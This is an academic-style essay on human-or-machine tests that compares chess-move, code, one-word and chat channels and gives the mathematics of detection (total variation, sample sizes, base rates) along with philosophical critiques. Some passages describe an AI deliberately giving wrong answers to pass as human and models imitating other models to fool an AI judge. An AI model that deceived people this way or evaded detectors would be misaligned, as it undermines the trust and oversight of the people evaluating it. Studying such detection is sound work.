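# What Human-or-Machine Tests Measure When the Judge Sees Only Moves, Code or Short Replies

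## The parts of a human-or-machine test, and how its channel can be narrowed

A human-or-machine test asks a judge to tell people from machines by their output alone. The best known is the Turing test, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, in which the judge types questions and reads the replies. In many other versions the judge sees far less, such as chess moves, mouse clicks, program code, a single word or a few minutes of chat. Websites run such tests on their visitors every day, and researchers use them to ask how closely a program reproduces human behaviour. How informative a verdict is depends on what the judge could see, and this was already true of the earliest version, which involved no conversation.

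Turing described a chess version of the test in 1948, at the end of *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. It involves three men. A and C are "rather poor chess players", and B operates a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand, as a computer would. C plays against an opponent in another room, who is either A choosing his own moves or B following the rules. Only the moves pass between the rooms, and C has to say which opponent he faces. Turing thought C might find this "quite difficult", and added that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment himself. He didn't report how many games were played or how many guesses were correct.

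Turing's 1953 essay on chess shows what such rules looked like. The operator lists every move open to the machine and every reply, then follows only forcing lines, mainly captures and recaptures, until none remain. He adds up the pieces on each side (a pawn counts 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5, a queen 10) and divides the machine's total by the opponent's. The machine plays the move that gives it the best ratio against the best replies, and a second score, for mobility and king safety, breaks ties. The rules that Turing devised with the economist David Champernowne in 1948 took about half an hour of calculation per move, according to *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019).

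The famous version came two years later, in Turing (1950). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* begins with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and the winning move in a chess endgame, so the new channel could also carry the chess moves used in the earlier version. He wrote that question and answer suited "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". It also let the interrogator ask follow-up questions, as an oral examiner does to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

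In 1948 Turing thought that learning languages would be the most impressive field for a machine, "since it is the most human of these activities", but that it depended too much on sense organs and movement. Chess needed only a way to see the board and announce a move. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, traces Turing's later shift from chess to conversation to arguments in Manchester in 1949. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as a testbed on the grounds that a machine can perform any art whose rules someone can specify, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson treated speech as the mark of human intelligence. Gonçalves infers Turing's motive from seminar minutes, Polanyi's later recollections and Turing's pencil marks on a copy of Jefferson's lecture. The inference is a good one, and it suggests that Turing adopted the wide channel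 of conversation as a concession to critics who thought the narrow channel of chess moves proved too little.

### The parts of a test

Both games are indistinguishability tests, in which a judge tries to tell two kinds of source apart by their output alone. Every such test has witnesses (Turing's word for the players under questioning), a channel, a judge, a decision rule and a human comparison group. The channel is everything the rules allow the judge to observe about a witness. The decision rule turns the judge's answers into a result, and the comparison group is the set of people whose output the machine has to match.

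Turing changed these parts from one version to the next. In his 1950 paper he proposed to ask whether the interrogator is wrong as often with the machine as with the man in the party game. Later in the paper he forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. In a 1952 BBC discussion he replaced the single interrogator with a jury, and the machine had to fool "a considerable proportion" of its members. The jury meets one witness at a time, and Turing insisted that some of the witnesses be real men, because otherwise a juror could answer "machine" every time without thinking. A juror who did this would be right about every machine and wrong about every human, so he would get a perfect score if only the machines were counted.

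The choice of judge matters as much. In Łupkowski's reading, Turing made player C weak to keep out chess experts, who would easily spot the paper machine. Łupkowski compares this with Turing's later rule that jurors "should not be expert about machines". Gonçalves (2025) adds a second reason in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. Turing believed that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent, so he expected experts to err towards scepticism, unlike a credulous public.

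Readers pay less attention to the comparison group, although it can decide the outcome by itself. If a grandmaster replaced A, the judge could identify the machine from the strength of the moves, even though the machine had not changed.

Scholars disagree about how literally to take Turing's tests. Gonçalves argues that the 1950 game was a thought experiment whose conditions Turing varied on purpose, while Łupkowski stresses that Turing was trying his ideas out in practice. Łupkowski's claim fits the chess game, which Turing said he had tried, and Gonçalves's fits the 1950 text, where Turing put off the conversational experiment to the end of the century.

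### Ways to narrow the channel

A channel is narrow if it allows only a few different messages, limits how many can be sent, or gives the judge little choice of questions. A designer can also narrow a test by replacing a live exchange with a recording, so the judge cannot ask follow-up questions, and by removing side channels. A side channel is information that reaches the judge outside the intended messages, such as response time or mouse movement.

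Turing removed most side channels but kept timing. The teleprinter hid voice and appearance, and in 1952 he remarked that a machine "can't make smudges on the paper". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, explains that the typed link filters out differences that have no bearing on whether a computer can think. The witness in the 1950 paper pauses for about thirty seconds before answering the sum, and in 1952 Turing allowed the machine to wait before replying to seem more human. Unless someone controlled for timing, it must also have been a side channel in the chess experiment, because if only one opponent needed half an hour for every move, C could tell them apart by timing alone.

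The table classifies five common kinds of test by these features. A CAPTCHA is an automated puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

| What the witness sends | Possible messages | Length | Who chooses the questions | Live or recorded | Typical side channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves | 20 at White's first turn, often a few dozen later | Dozens of moves | The judge, but only through moves on the board | Live against the judge, or a game record | Thinking time |
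| CAPTCHA answers | A short string, or some squares to click | One answer or a few | A program | Live | Mouse path and timing, if the site collects them |
| Program code | Practically unlimited | A few lines to many files | Whoever sets the task | Usually recorded | Usually none; the edits and pauses are gone |
| One word | Tens of thousands | One message | The experimenter, with one fixed prompt | Usually recorded | Usually none |
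| Five-minute chat | Practically unlimited | A handful of short replies | The judge | Live | Reply time, unless the software disguises it |

Channels can be narrow in different ways, so they can't all be ranked on a single scale. A long program contains far more text than a five-minute chat, but its reader cannot ask the author why a variable has an odd name. The chat allows such questions and is narrow only because it is short. Two restricted tests may therefore leave out quite different evidence, and a result from one does not apply to the other without an argument.

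### Two reasons a judge can fail

When a judge cannot tell human from machine, the fault may lie in the output or in the judge.

An encoding failure occurs when the output holds no information about its source. Suppose a friend answers a text message with "OK". She may have typed it or tapped a reply that her phone suggested, but the text is the same either way, so studying it can't reveal which she did. Similarly, a chess player in check with only one legal move will play that move, whether the player is human or machine. The total variation distance between the two sources, which measures how much two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1, is then zero.

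A readout failure occurs when the output contains the information but the judge does not extract it. For example, a customer gets three emails over a month from "Anna" at an online shop, each with the same odd misspelling in the second line. If he compared them, he would see that they came from a template, but he reads and deletes them one at a time and thinks of Anna as a person. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses "readout" in a related sense, to describe how interrogators' choices depend on linguistic features of the replies.

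A better judge, or the same judge with better tools, can fix a readout failure. Fixing an encoding failure requires changing what the channel carries, by allowing more messages, asking different questions or restoring a side channel.

Turing's chess game looks like a readout failure, at least if his 1948 machine resembled the one he published later. The published rules leave very little to chance, so the same position nearly always produces the same move. A judge with a copy of the rules could work out the machine's move at each turn, and a human opponent would soon play a different one. The moves therefore contained the evidence, but C had no copy of the rules and would have needed hours of arithmetic to use one. Turing made the general point in 1948, when he wrote that one observer may find a thing intelligent and another not, because the second has "found out the rules of its behaviour".

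### What the channel does to the human witness

So far the human witness has been a fixed standard for the machine to reach. In *Turing's First Imitation Game*, Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) argue that Turing's 1948 chess experiment also brought the human closer to the machine, and they call it a "human-approximates-machine" game. They start by asking why Turing wanted a poor chess player as player A, when a human player of any strength would have served if he only wanted a task that takes intelligence.

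Temtsin and Bartneck answer in two steps. First, chess demands concentration within strict rules, and Turing had written earlier in the same report that a man approximates a machine when he is "concentrating" and shuts out distractions. Second, they cite studies of how people choose moves, in which weaker players rely more on searching through possibilities and stronger players more on recognising familiar positions. A poor player is thus closer to the paper machine, which only searches. If C cannot tell the two apart, part of the reason is that the conditions have made A's play more mechanical. Temtsin and Bartneck add that this does not establish that the machine is intelligent.

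This is a shaky account of what Turing meant. The quotation ends at "approximates a machine", but Turing's sentence continues with "without interference". By interference he meant outside input that alters a machine's behaviour, such as new instructions, and the passage is about education. He had just described a man, in so far as he is a machine, as one subject to a great deal of interference. Concentration makes him a machine free of interference, which is a smaller change than the shortened quotation suggests. Turing also made the remark well before he described the chess experiment, and he did not connect the two. A plainer explanation for the poor player is that the paper machine played only a "not very bad" game, and a fair comparison needs a human of about the same strength.

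Narrowing a channel can affect how the human witness appears to the judge in two ways. It can hide behaviour that would have marked him as human. A chess player may mutter and change his mind over the board, for example, but the judge sees only his moves. It can also change the behaviour itself, because someone who has a rule-bound task and can send nothing else will attend to the rules. Temtsin and Bartneck suggest that this applies to coding and debugging, since programmers already follow a language's rules and search for solutions that pass a test. A machine may therefore be harder to identify in a narrower test even if it is no more like a person in general.

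### Traits, skills and style

In AI research, alignment means getting systems to act as the people responsible for them intend. An alignment-relevant trait is a lasting disposition that affects whether a system is safe to rely on, such as honesty, cooperation, rule-following or a hidden aim. It differs from a skill, which is something the system can do, and from humanlike style, which is how closely the system's output resembles people's.

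A list in Turing's 1950 paper of things people said no machine would ever do shows how easily disposition, skill and style are confused. It includes being kind, telling right from wrong, using words properly and making mistakes. Kindness is a disposition, using words properly is a skill, and making mistakes, in a test of this sort, is mostly style. Telling right from wrong sounds like a disposition but is a skill, because someone can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway.

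The sum in the 1950 paper separates them more clearly. The interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764, and after the pause the witness answers 105621. The right answer is 105721. Turing says elsewhere in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic errors deliberately so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. Such a machine has the skill to add but the style of a person who adds badly, which it imitates by giving a different answer from the one it calculated. This is poor evidence of dishonesty as a trait, because the rules of the game invite deception and the interrogator knows it. To learn whether a witness is honest, a judge needs situations where a false answer would benefit the witness but no rule permits it, and some way to check the answer. Chess moves can't provide this evidence because they aren't claims that could be true or false.

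## The mathematics of telling two sources apart through a small channel

A judge who knew exactly how often people and machines send each possible message would still make mistakes, because people and machines sometimes send the same message. The number of mistakes depends on how much the two sources overlap. Each source has a probability distribution, which lists every message the channel allows and how often the source sends it. Here P is the human distribution and Q is the machine's.

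### The best possible judge

Suppose a witness answers one question, and the only replies allowed are "yes", "no" and "not sure". The table gives invented figures for 100 people and 100 machines.

| Reply | People | Machines | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 30 | Human | 50 |
| No | 30 | 30 | Either | 30 |
| Not sure | 20 | 40 | Machine | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | 120 of 200 |

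For each reply, the best judge names the source that sends it more often, and is right 60 per cent of the time. No other rule can do better, because this one already uses the larger of the two numbers in every row.

The total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the example it is ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. To get from there to accuracy, suppose people and machines are equally common. Each message x then adds ½ max(P(x), Q(x)) to the best judge's accuracy. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and P and Q each add up to 1 over all messages, so the total is

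best accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

A TV of 0.2 again gives 60 per cent accuracy. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same result, expressed as a minimum error of ½ (1 − TV), and applies it to essays. Perfect detection needs a TV of 1, which means that the machine could never produce an essay that a person might write.

### What a real judge's score proves

Nobody running a real test knows P and Q, so judges work from hunches. A judge in the example might believe machines are blunt, and so attribute every "no" to a machine and every other reply to a person. He would be right about 70% of the people and 30% of the machines. Detectability is the average of those two rates, here 0.5, which is chance. This is a readout failure, because a better judge would have reached 0.6 on the same replies.

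Le Cam's lemma determines how much one can infer about the sources from a judge's score. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. Any judge can be described by the set A of messages that he attributes to machines. He mistakes a share P(A) of the people for machines and a share 1 − Q(A) of the machines for people, so his two error rates add up to 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)). TV is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all sets of messages, so the error rates cannot add up to less than 1 − TV.

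Rearranging this shows that TV is at least 2*a* − 1 when a judge has accuracy *a*. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time therefore proves that the two sources differ, with a TV of at least 0.4. A judge who is right only 30 per cent of the time proves the same, because reversing the verdicts would make them right 70 per cent of the time. A judge who is right half the time shows only that TV is zero or more, which is true of any two sources, so a result at chance doesn't prove that the sources are the same. With few trials, the measured accuracy needs a margin of error before it goes into the formula.

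In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) distinguish two standards of imitation. In their version of the test, any program can be the judge or the target of imitation. An imitator passes if one particular judge is right at most slightly more than half the time. "Statistical" imitation is much stricter, because the output distributions of the imitator and the target must be close after every possible conversation. Mitropolsky and colleagues concede that there is no good way to test for it, because there are infinitely many conversations to try.

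Text detectors usually produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold for an alarm. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, show that the same limit applies. The share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV, so catching 90 per cent of them with 1 per cent false alarms requires a TV of at least 0.89. They also bound the AUROC, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one (ties count half), by ½ + TV − TV²/2. In the three-reply example the bound is 0.68, but the best possible detector reaches only 0.63, so the bound is not attainable for every pair of sources. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that it is, an error that changes the constants in their results but not the general form.

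### Cutting a channel down

To narrow a channel is to compute something simpler from the original output, for example by deleting the response times, keeping only the first word or merging several replies into one. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no such step can make the sources easier to tell apart. If X is the original output and Y is what remains, then

TV(P_Y, Q_Y) ≤ TV(P_X, Q_X).

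A judge who has X can work out Y from it, so he can do at least as well as a judge who has only Y. The same holds for learning anything else about the witness. Let T be a trait such as honesty, and let I(T; X) be the mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about T. Then I(T; Y) ≤ I(T; X), provided that Y comes from X alone, with no further input from the witness.

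How much information is lost by merging answers depends on which answers are merged. If an experimenter merges "yes" and "no" into "gave an answer", people answer 80 per cent of the time and machines 60 per cent, so TV is still 0.2. If the experimenter instead merges "yes" and "not sure", both sources fall into the merged category 70 per cent of the time. TV is then zero and no judge can do better than chance, so what was a readout failure is now an encoding failure.

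A machine that passes a wide test therefore also passes every narrower test derived from it, if "passing" means that TV is small and no judge could succeed. The reverse is false, because in the second merger the machine passes perfectly on the merged replies but not on the originals. A particular judge may still do better with less to look at. For example, someone charmed by a chatbot's jokes might have identified it as a machine from a list of its reply times. The narrow test must also be a reduction of the wide one, so the result doesn't carry over from a chat about films to a chess game.

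The inequality also weakens some of the evidence for Sadasivan and colleagues' best-known claim, that detection will get harder as language models improve because better models will lower TV. There are too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so the team sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token (a word or part of a word) with its group's label, and compared the resulting sequences. The distance between human web text and the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, shrank from the smallest version to the largest. But five labels make a very narrow channel, so the measured distances are only lower bounds on the real ones, and a lower bound can fall while the real distance stays the same. A second experiment avoids this problem by training small networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which the exact TV can be computed. TV fell as the networks grew, which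 supports the claim for a toy language.

A well-chosen cut, on the other hand, increases the number of samples a judge needs by no more than a logarithmic factor, even if it reduces each sample to one of only two values. Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025) show this in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* for independent samples and a judge who knows both distributions, P and Q, and picks the cut accordingly. The result supports tests that reduce each chess move to whether it matches an engine's choice, so long as matching is where the two sources differ. It gives no guarantee for a judge who doesn't know P and Q.

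### How much a move or a word can carry

One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so a message chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits. Chess offers more than 30 legal moves per turn on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a paper on teams of chess programs. If there are 35 legal moves, one move carries at most 5.1 bits, while a word from a vocabulary of 20,000 carries at most 14.3. Forty such moves carry at most 205 bits, about as much as 14 such words.

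Real play carries much less information, because some moves are far more likely than others. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a program to predict people's moves in online games from the position and both players' ratings. It picked the right move 53 per cent of the time, with an average perplexity of 4.07. Perplexity is normally the number of equally likely options that would leave a forecaster just as uncertain, so 4.07 corresponds to about 2 bits per move, or 80 bits for the 40-move game. Tang and colleagues give the 4.07 in bits, which is hard to believe, because a well-calibrated forecaster who is right 53 per cent of the time faces only about 3.4 bits of uncertainty, even with no idea which of 34 other moves to expect otherwise.

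Most of these bits have nothing to do with whether the player is human. In the three-reply example, a reply can carry up to 1.58 bits, but only about 0.04 bits are about its source. But the answer to whether a player is human contains at most one bit, and a single chess move can carry several. A small channel therefore rarely protects a machine from discovery in a chess game. The machine is protected if it uses the available moves in much the same proportions as people do.

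### How evidence adds up

A weak clue becomes a strong one if it is repeated often enough. Suppose one player matches an engine's first choice on 50 per cent of moves and another on 55 per cent, and the judge records only whether each move matches. TV for one move is 0.05, so the best judge is right 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Over many moves he can count the matches and set a threshold. To keep both kinds of error at 5 per cent he needs about

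n = z² (√(p(1−p)) + √(q(1−q)))² / (p − q)²

moves, where p and q are the two matching rates and z = 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5 per cent of a bell curve at one end. For 55 against 50 per cent this gives 1,077 moves, or 27 games at 40 moves each, and the judge should name the stronger matcher if he counts 566 matches or more. For 70 against 50 per cent it gives only 62 moves, less than two games. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it. Chess cheating detection depends on comparisons of this kind.

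Chakraborty and colleagues prove a more general version in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, who were pessimistic about detection. If TV for a single text is δ, a number of independent texts proportional to 1/δ² is always enough for reliable detection. Their inequality guarantees 95 per cent accuracy after about 6/δ² texts, which is 2,400 for a δ of 0.05. This is more than 1,077 because the guarantee must cover every pair of sources at that distance, including the hardest to tell apart.

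Other pairs of sources need far fewer messages. A machine might write like a person except that 5 per cent of its messages contain a phrase no person ever uses. TV is again 0.05, but a judge who saw 59 messages would catch the machine 95 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to a rare harmful act. TV for one message therefore determines how well a judge can do with that message, but not how fast he improves with more of them.

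The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. One considers how well a judge can classify a single text as the distance between the sources shrinks, while the other keeps that distance fixed and increases the number of texts. Collecting more texts, as Chakraborty and colleagues propose, works only if the judge knows that the texts share a source, as posts from one social media account usually do. If a test takes one word from each of 10,000 strangers, the judge has plenty of data about the group but still only one word for classifying each stranger.

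Their experiments are weaker than their theorem. In one, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73 to 97 per cent when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If the scores follow bell curves, a second independent text should raise 73 per cent only to about 81, so something besides the extra evidence probably contributed. In another, the estimated AUROC of the best possible detector rose from 58 to 97 per cent as the unit of comparison grew from single words to six-word phrases. But six-word phrases seldom repeat, so with 500 passages per source, two batches of human text would also look far apart.

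All these counts assume independent observations, but moves in the same game are related. A recapture is often obvious to everyone, and a sharp game can produce a long run of forced moves. Matches therefore come in clusters, so 1,077 moves provide less evidence than 1,077 unrelated positions would. If the correlation between moves in the same game were as low as 0.05, the standard correction for 40-move games would multiply the number needed by 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95. The judge would then need nearly 3,200 moves from 80 games. Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem for dependent text includes a similar correction, which grows with the number of sentences on the same topic and how strongly those sentences depend on each other.

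A mistaken baseline is worse, because collecting more moves doesn't help. If the games happened to be easy, the 50 per cent player might match the engine 53 per cent of the time. The judge with a threshold of 566 would then misidentify this player more than 60 per cent of the time, and a longer record would only make him surer of his mistake. Baselines do shift by this much. Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, agreed with 37 per cent of human moves in their "Skilled" group and 45 per cent in their "Master" group, a larger difference than the five-point gap the judge is looking for. Schnell makes the same objection about prose, arguing that a schoolchild's exam answer and a novelist's fifteenth draft can hardly be samples from one human distribution P.

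### Choosing the questions

So far the judge has had to take whatever messages came. A judge who picks the questions can change P and Q, even if the replies are as short as before. In Schnell's formulation, each questioning strategy produces its own pair of distributions over transcripts, and the best judge uses the strategy with the largest TV.

The Saavedra position, from an 1895 chess study, shows how this works. White has a king on c2 and a pawn on c7, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4, and it is White's move. Promoting the pawn to a queen, as beginners learn to do, throws away the win. Black gives check by moving the rook to c4, and White can do no better than take it with the queen. Black is then not in check but has no legal move, so the game is a draw by stalemate. Promoting the pawn to a rook wins, because after the same check and capture the black king can still move to a2.

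A modern engine finds the rook promotion at once. If 80 per cent of weak players promote to a queen and the rest promote to a rook, TV between those players and the engine is 0.8, and a judge who sees this one move will be right 90 per cent of the time. White has only seven legal moves in this position, so the move carries at most 2.8 bits. The judge has therefore raised TV while using a narrower channel than an average turn provides. This position wouldn't separate the engine from a grandmaster who knows the study, and it might not separate weak players from a program built to copy them.

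*Modeling the Centaur* suggests other differences to look for. It compares Maia, the predecessor of Maia-2, with Leela, an engine trained to win, in positions where they recommended different moves. Leela was more likely to choose flanking moves, which stay within the three files at one edge of the board. Maia's choices showed most of the human habits examined, but not a reluctance to move pieces backwards. This evidence is indirect because Maia stands in for people, but it suggests that a judge should test a supposed human habit before relying on it.

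Questions can also exploit what only one source knows. In an example from Mitropolsky and colleagues, an agent asks for a password known only to copies of itself, so one short reply completely separates the copies from an imitator. They also tested language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 had to decide whether it was talking to another copy of itself or to Gemini 3.1 Pro pretending to be one. It was right 40 per cent of the time with one turn and 90 per cent with three or more. Extra turns bring both more replies and better-chosen questions, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped Claude. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, gained nothing from extra turns when it judged Gemini's imitation of it.

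Adapting to earlier answers helps a judge mainly when it changes how the witness behaves. Kazemi and colleagues analyse a judge who receives independent samples from fixed, known sources and can choose only which features of each sample to keep. Revising that choice after every sample reduces the number of samples needed by at most a factor of four. A judge reading a file of finished games is in roughly this position, but a judge who plays against the witness can steer the game towards positions that the file may not contain.

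### Base rates

The formula ½ + TV/2 assumes that half the witnesses are machines. If only 10 in 100 are, "not sure" is still the most suspicious reply in the three-reply example, but it now comes from 18 people for every 4 machines. So the most accurate judge ignores the replies and calls everyone human, which is right 90 per cent of the time but never catches a machine.

Base rates also determine how far to trust an accusation. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. Among 10,000 essays of which 1 per cent are AI-written, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16 per cent of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-written, 95 per cent of its flags are correct. The detector's detectability score is 0.95 in both cases.

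The chess calculation used the same two error rates. If one player in a hundred is the 55 per cent matcher, about five out of six players the judge flags after 1,077 moves will be wrongly accused. For 95 per cent of his accusations to be correct, he would have to flag only about 1 in 2,000 of the other players. To do that and still catch 95 per cent of the matchers, he would need about 2,400 independent moves from each player.

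## Philosophers' arguments about restricted tests

Total variation distance determines how often a judge can identify a machine, but not what a machine must be like to pass. Philosophers have argued about the second question since the 1960s. Most of them asked whether a machine that passes is intelligent, and their answers depend heavily on what the judge can ask.

### A game with one move

In *The Imitation Game* (1964), the American philosopher Keith Gunderson replaced the questions and answers in Turing's party game with toe-stepping. The interrogator puts his foot through an opening in the wall and has to work out whether a man or a woman on the other side stepped on his toes. Gunderson then replaces one of the players with a box of rocks, which drops a rock on the foot when it interrupts a beam of light. The interrogator does no better than before.

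The box does as well as a person in such a game, but it plainly isn't thinking, so doing as well can't prove that a machine thinks. Gunderson concluded that matching a person's results is not enough, because a different process can produce them. His second objection also applies to conversation. A salesman who calls his vacuum cleaner all-purpose but shows only that it picks up dust has demonstrated one purpose. Answering questions is likewise only one of the things that thinking people do.

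The usual reply is that toe-stepping is a single act, whereas Turing's interrogator can ask for a sonnet and then a sum, and a box with only one ability could not produce both. This answers Gunderson on open conversation, but not on any test that resembles toe-stepping, such as one that asks every witness for a single word in reply to the same prompt. The judge in such a test cannot check for flexible behaviour because he cannot change the question. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, lists Gunderson among the philosophers who think that intelligence needs some further ingredient, in his case this flexibility.

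### When any question may come

Dennett (2004) developed that reply into a defence of the test in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985. He argued that even an ordinary question can call on general knowledge and skill in applying it. The judge may ask about anything, so nobody can prepare the answers one by one. A machine that can handle any question must therefore have abilities that would also show up outside the test. Dennett called this the quick-probe assumption and judged Turing's version of the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

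His comparison was a quick test for great cities. He proposed that a great city is one where, on any given day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. The test works because a place with all of these normally has much more. But a small town that wanted to pass could hire some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. Once the town knows what the inspector will look for, finding those things is no longer evidence of anything else. Similarly, if a conversation is limited to one subject, a programmer can prepare for that subject alone.

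Shieber reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the test to an interactive proof, a computer science method in which a verifier becomes convinced of a claim by putting unpredictable challenges to the person who makes it. The proof convinces only the verifier, because an onlooker can't tell whether the two agreed on the challenges beforehand. If a judge stays with topics that the program handles well, the transcript will be impressive but worthless as evidence of general ability. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". Anyone who judges from recorded chats faces this problem.

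The weak point in Dennett's defence is the judge, who may ask very little even when free to ask anything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) objects that a test should not depend on how gullible people are. His example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It picks out keywords and turns them into questions, so if someone mentions their father, it asks them to say more about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block adds that ELIZA rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore what it can do.

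The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, is another example. McDermott (2013) complains in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that its interviews usually lasted five minutes and that the organisers asked judges not to probe too sharply. Yet the transcripts show that simple questioning easily exposed the programs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. Dennett's argument therefore holds for tests in which judges use their freedom to ask anything, but a rule that permits any question does not ensure that they will.

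### Many mechanisms, one output

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, objected that restricted tests leave many explanations open. Many different mechanisms can produce a single human ability, such as playing chess or adding numbers, so a machine's success at one is weak evidence that it works as people do. Each further ability that the same machine must reproduce rules out some mechanisms. Harnad therefore wanted a Total Turing Test, which would cover everything people can do, including seeing and handling objects.

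A judge who sees only the answers cannot distinguish between witnesses who add two-digit numbers correctly by different methods. One witness might have memorised the answers for all 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99, another might carry digits as children learn to do at school, and a third might count up one at a time. If the judge asks them to add three-digit numbers, the first witness fails. If he can also time the replies, he can identify the third, who takes longer over larger numbers. By the data processing inequality, a test widened in this way still rules out every mechanism that the narrower test ruled out.

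The same reasoning applies to character. Someone might return a lost wallet because he is honest or because he is a thief who has noticed a security camera, and an observer who sees only the wallet being returned can't tell which.

Critics have objected more to Harnad's remedy, the Total Turing Test, than to his diagnosis. McDermott notes that nobody has settled its rules, such as where the judges stand or whether the robots know that they are robots. *Peeking behind the screen*, by the psychologist Robert French, argues that a stronger test is unnecessary because typed questions are already too hard for any machine that hasn't lived a human life. Even if a robot passed the full test, more than one mechanism could explain its behavior. But none of these objections defends tests of a mere fragment of human behavior, against which Harnad's argument is strongest.

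### A table of stored replies

Block's own argument targets the unrestricted test. He starts with the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so a large enough team could in principle list every one in which one party responds sensibly throughout. A very simple machine could then look up what the judge has typed so far and send the next line from the list. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that how a machine produces its replies also matters.

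He supports this with a chess story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. The moves contain real skill, but a judge who saw only the moves couldn't tell that the skill isn't Jones's.

McDermott disputes Block's toaster remark. If scientists had a program that fully modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table by working out its reply to every possible input. Anyone who thinks the original program has a mind needs a reason to deny one to the table, which McDermott regards as an optimised form of the same program. This is a serious objection to Block's conclusion about conversation. It gives much less reason to attribute a mind to a table of 8,100 sums, because filling in that table doesn't require one.

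### How long a table can last

Block knew that his table would be enormous. He cites a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so an hour's exchange of 100 such sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, even if no one could build it. Shieber accepts the logical point but denies that it matters for real machines, because a real table could store only surprisingly short conversations.

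Shieber's calculation assumes that English carries about 5 bits per word. Each extra word from the judge therefore multiplies the number of possible inputs by 2⁵, or 32, on average. The table needs an entry for each possible input, so it needs about 32ⁿ entries after *n* words. Shieber generously assumes that the observable universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. Since 32¹³³ is about 10²⁰⁰, a table the size of the universe could cover only about 133 words from the judge, or 40 seconds of speech at 200 words a minute.

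A later calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) includes the time a signal needs to cross the table, which reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A table with a one-mile radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could sustain 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about 19 words.

These times assume that the judge does all the talking. In an ordinary conversation the table would last longer because, as McDermott notes, it doesn't have to branch on its own replies. If the judge spends half of a five-minute chat typing at 40 words a minute, he sends 100 words, and the table needs 32¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, entries. That would fit within Shieber's generous estimate of the universe's capacity but not within the 10¹²⁰ bits he considers more realistic, and it is far more than people could build.

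A judge hears only a few conversations, so Shieber also has to justify drawing conclusions about the rest. He treats each test as a random sample from everything the judge could have asked. If a machine could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would respond sensibly in at least 75 of 100 such tests is below e^(−100/16), or about 1 in 500. The exact probability is much lower, at most about 1 in 3.5 million. But the inference covers only the kinds of conversations that were sampled. If every question was about films, 100 good results show only that the machine can talk about films.

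Restricting a test can make the table of stored replies small enough to build easily. The figures below assume one stored reply for each input the judge might have sent.

| Test | What the judge can send | Stored replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Toe-stepping, or one word in reply to a fixed prompt | Nothing that varies | 1 |
| Ending with king and rook against king | Any legal move, for as long as the game lasts | Under 500,000 |
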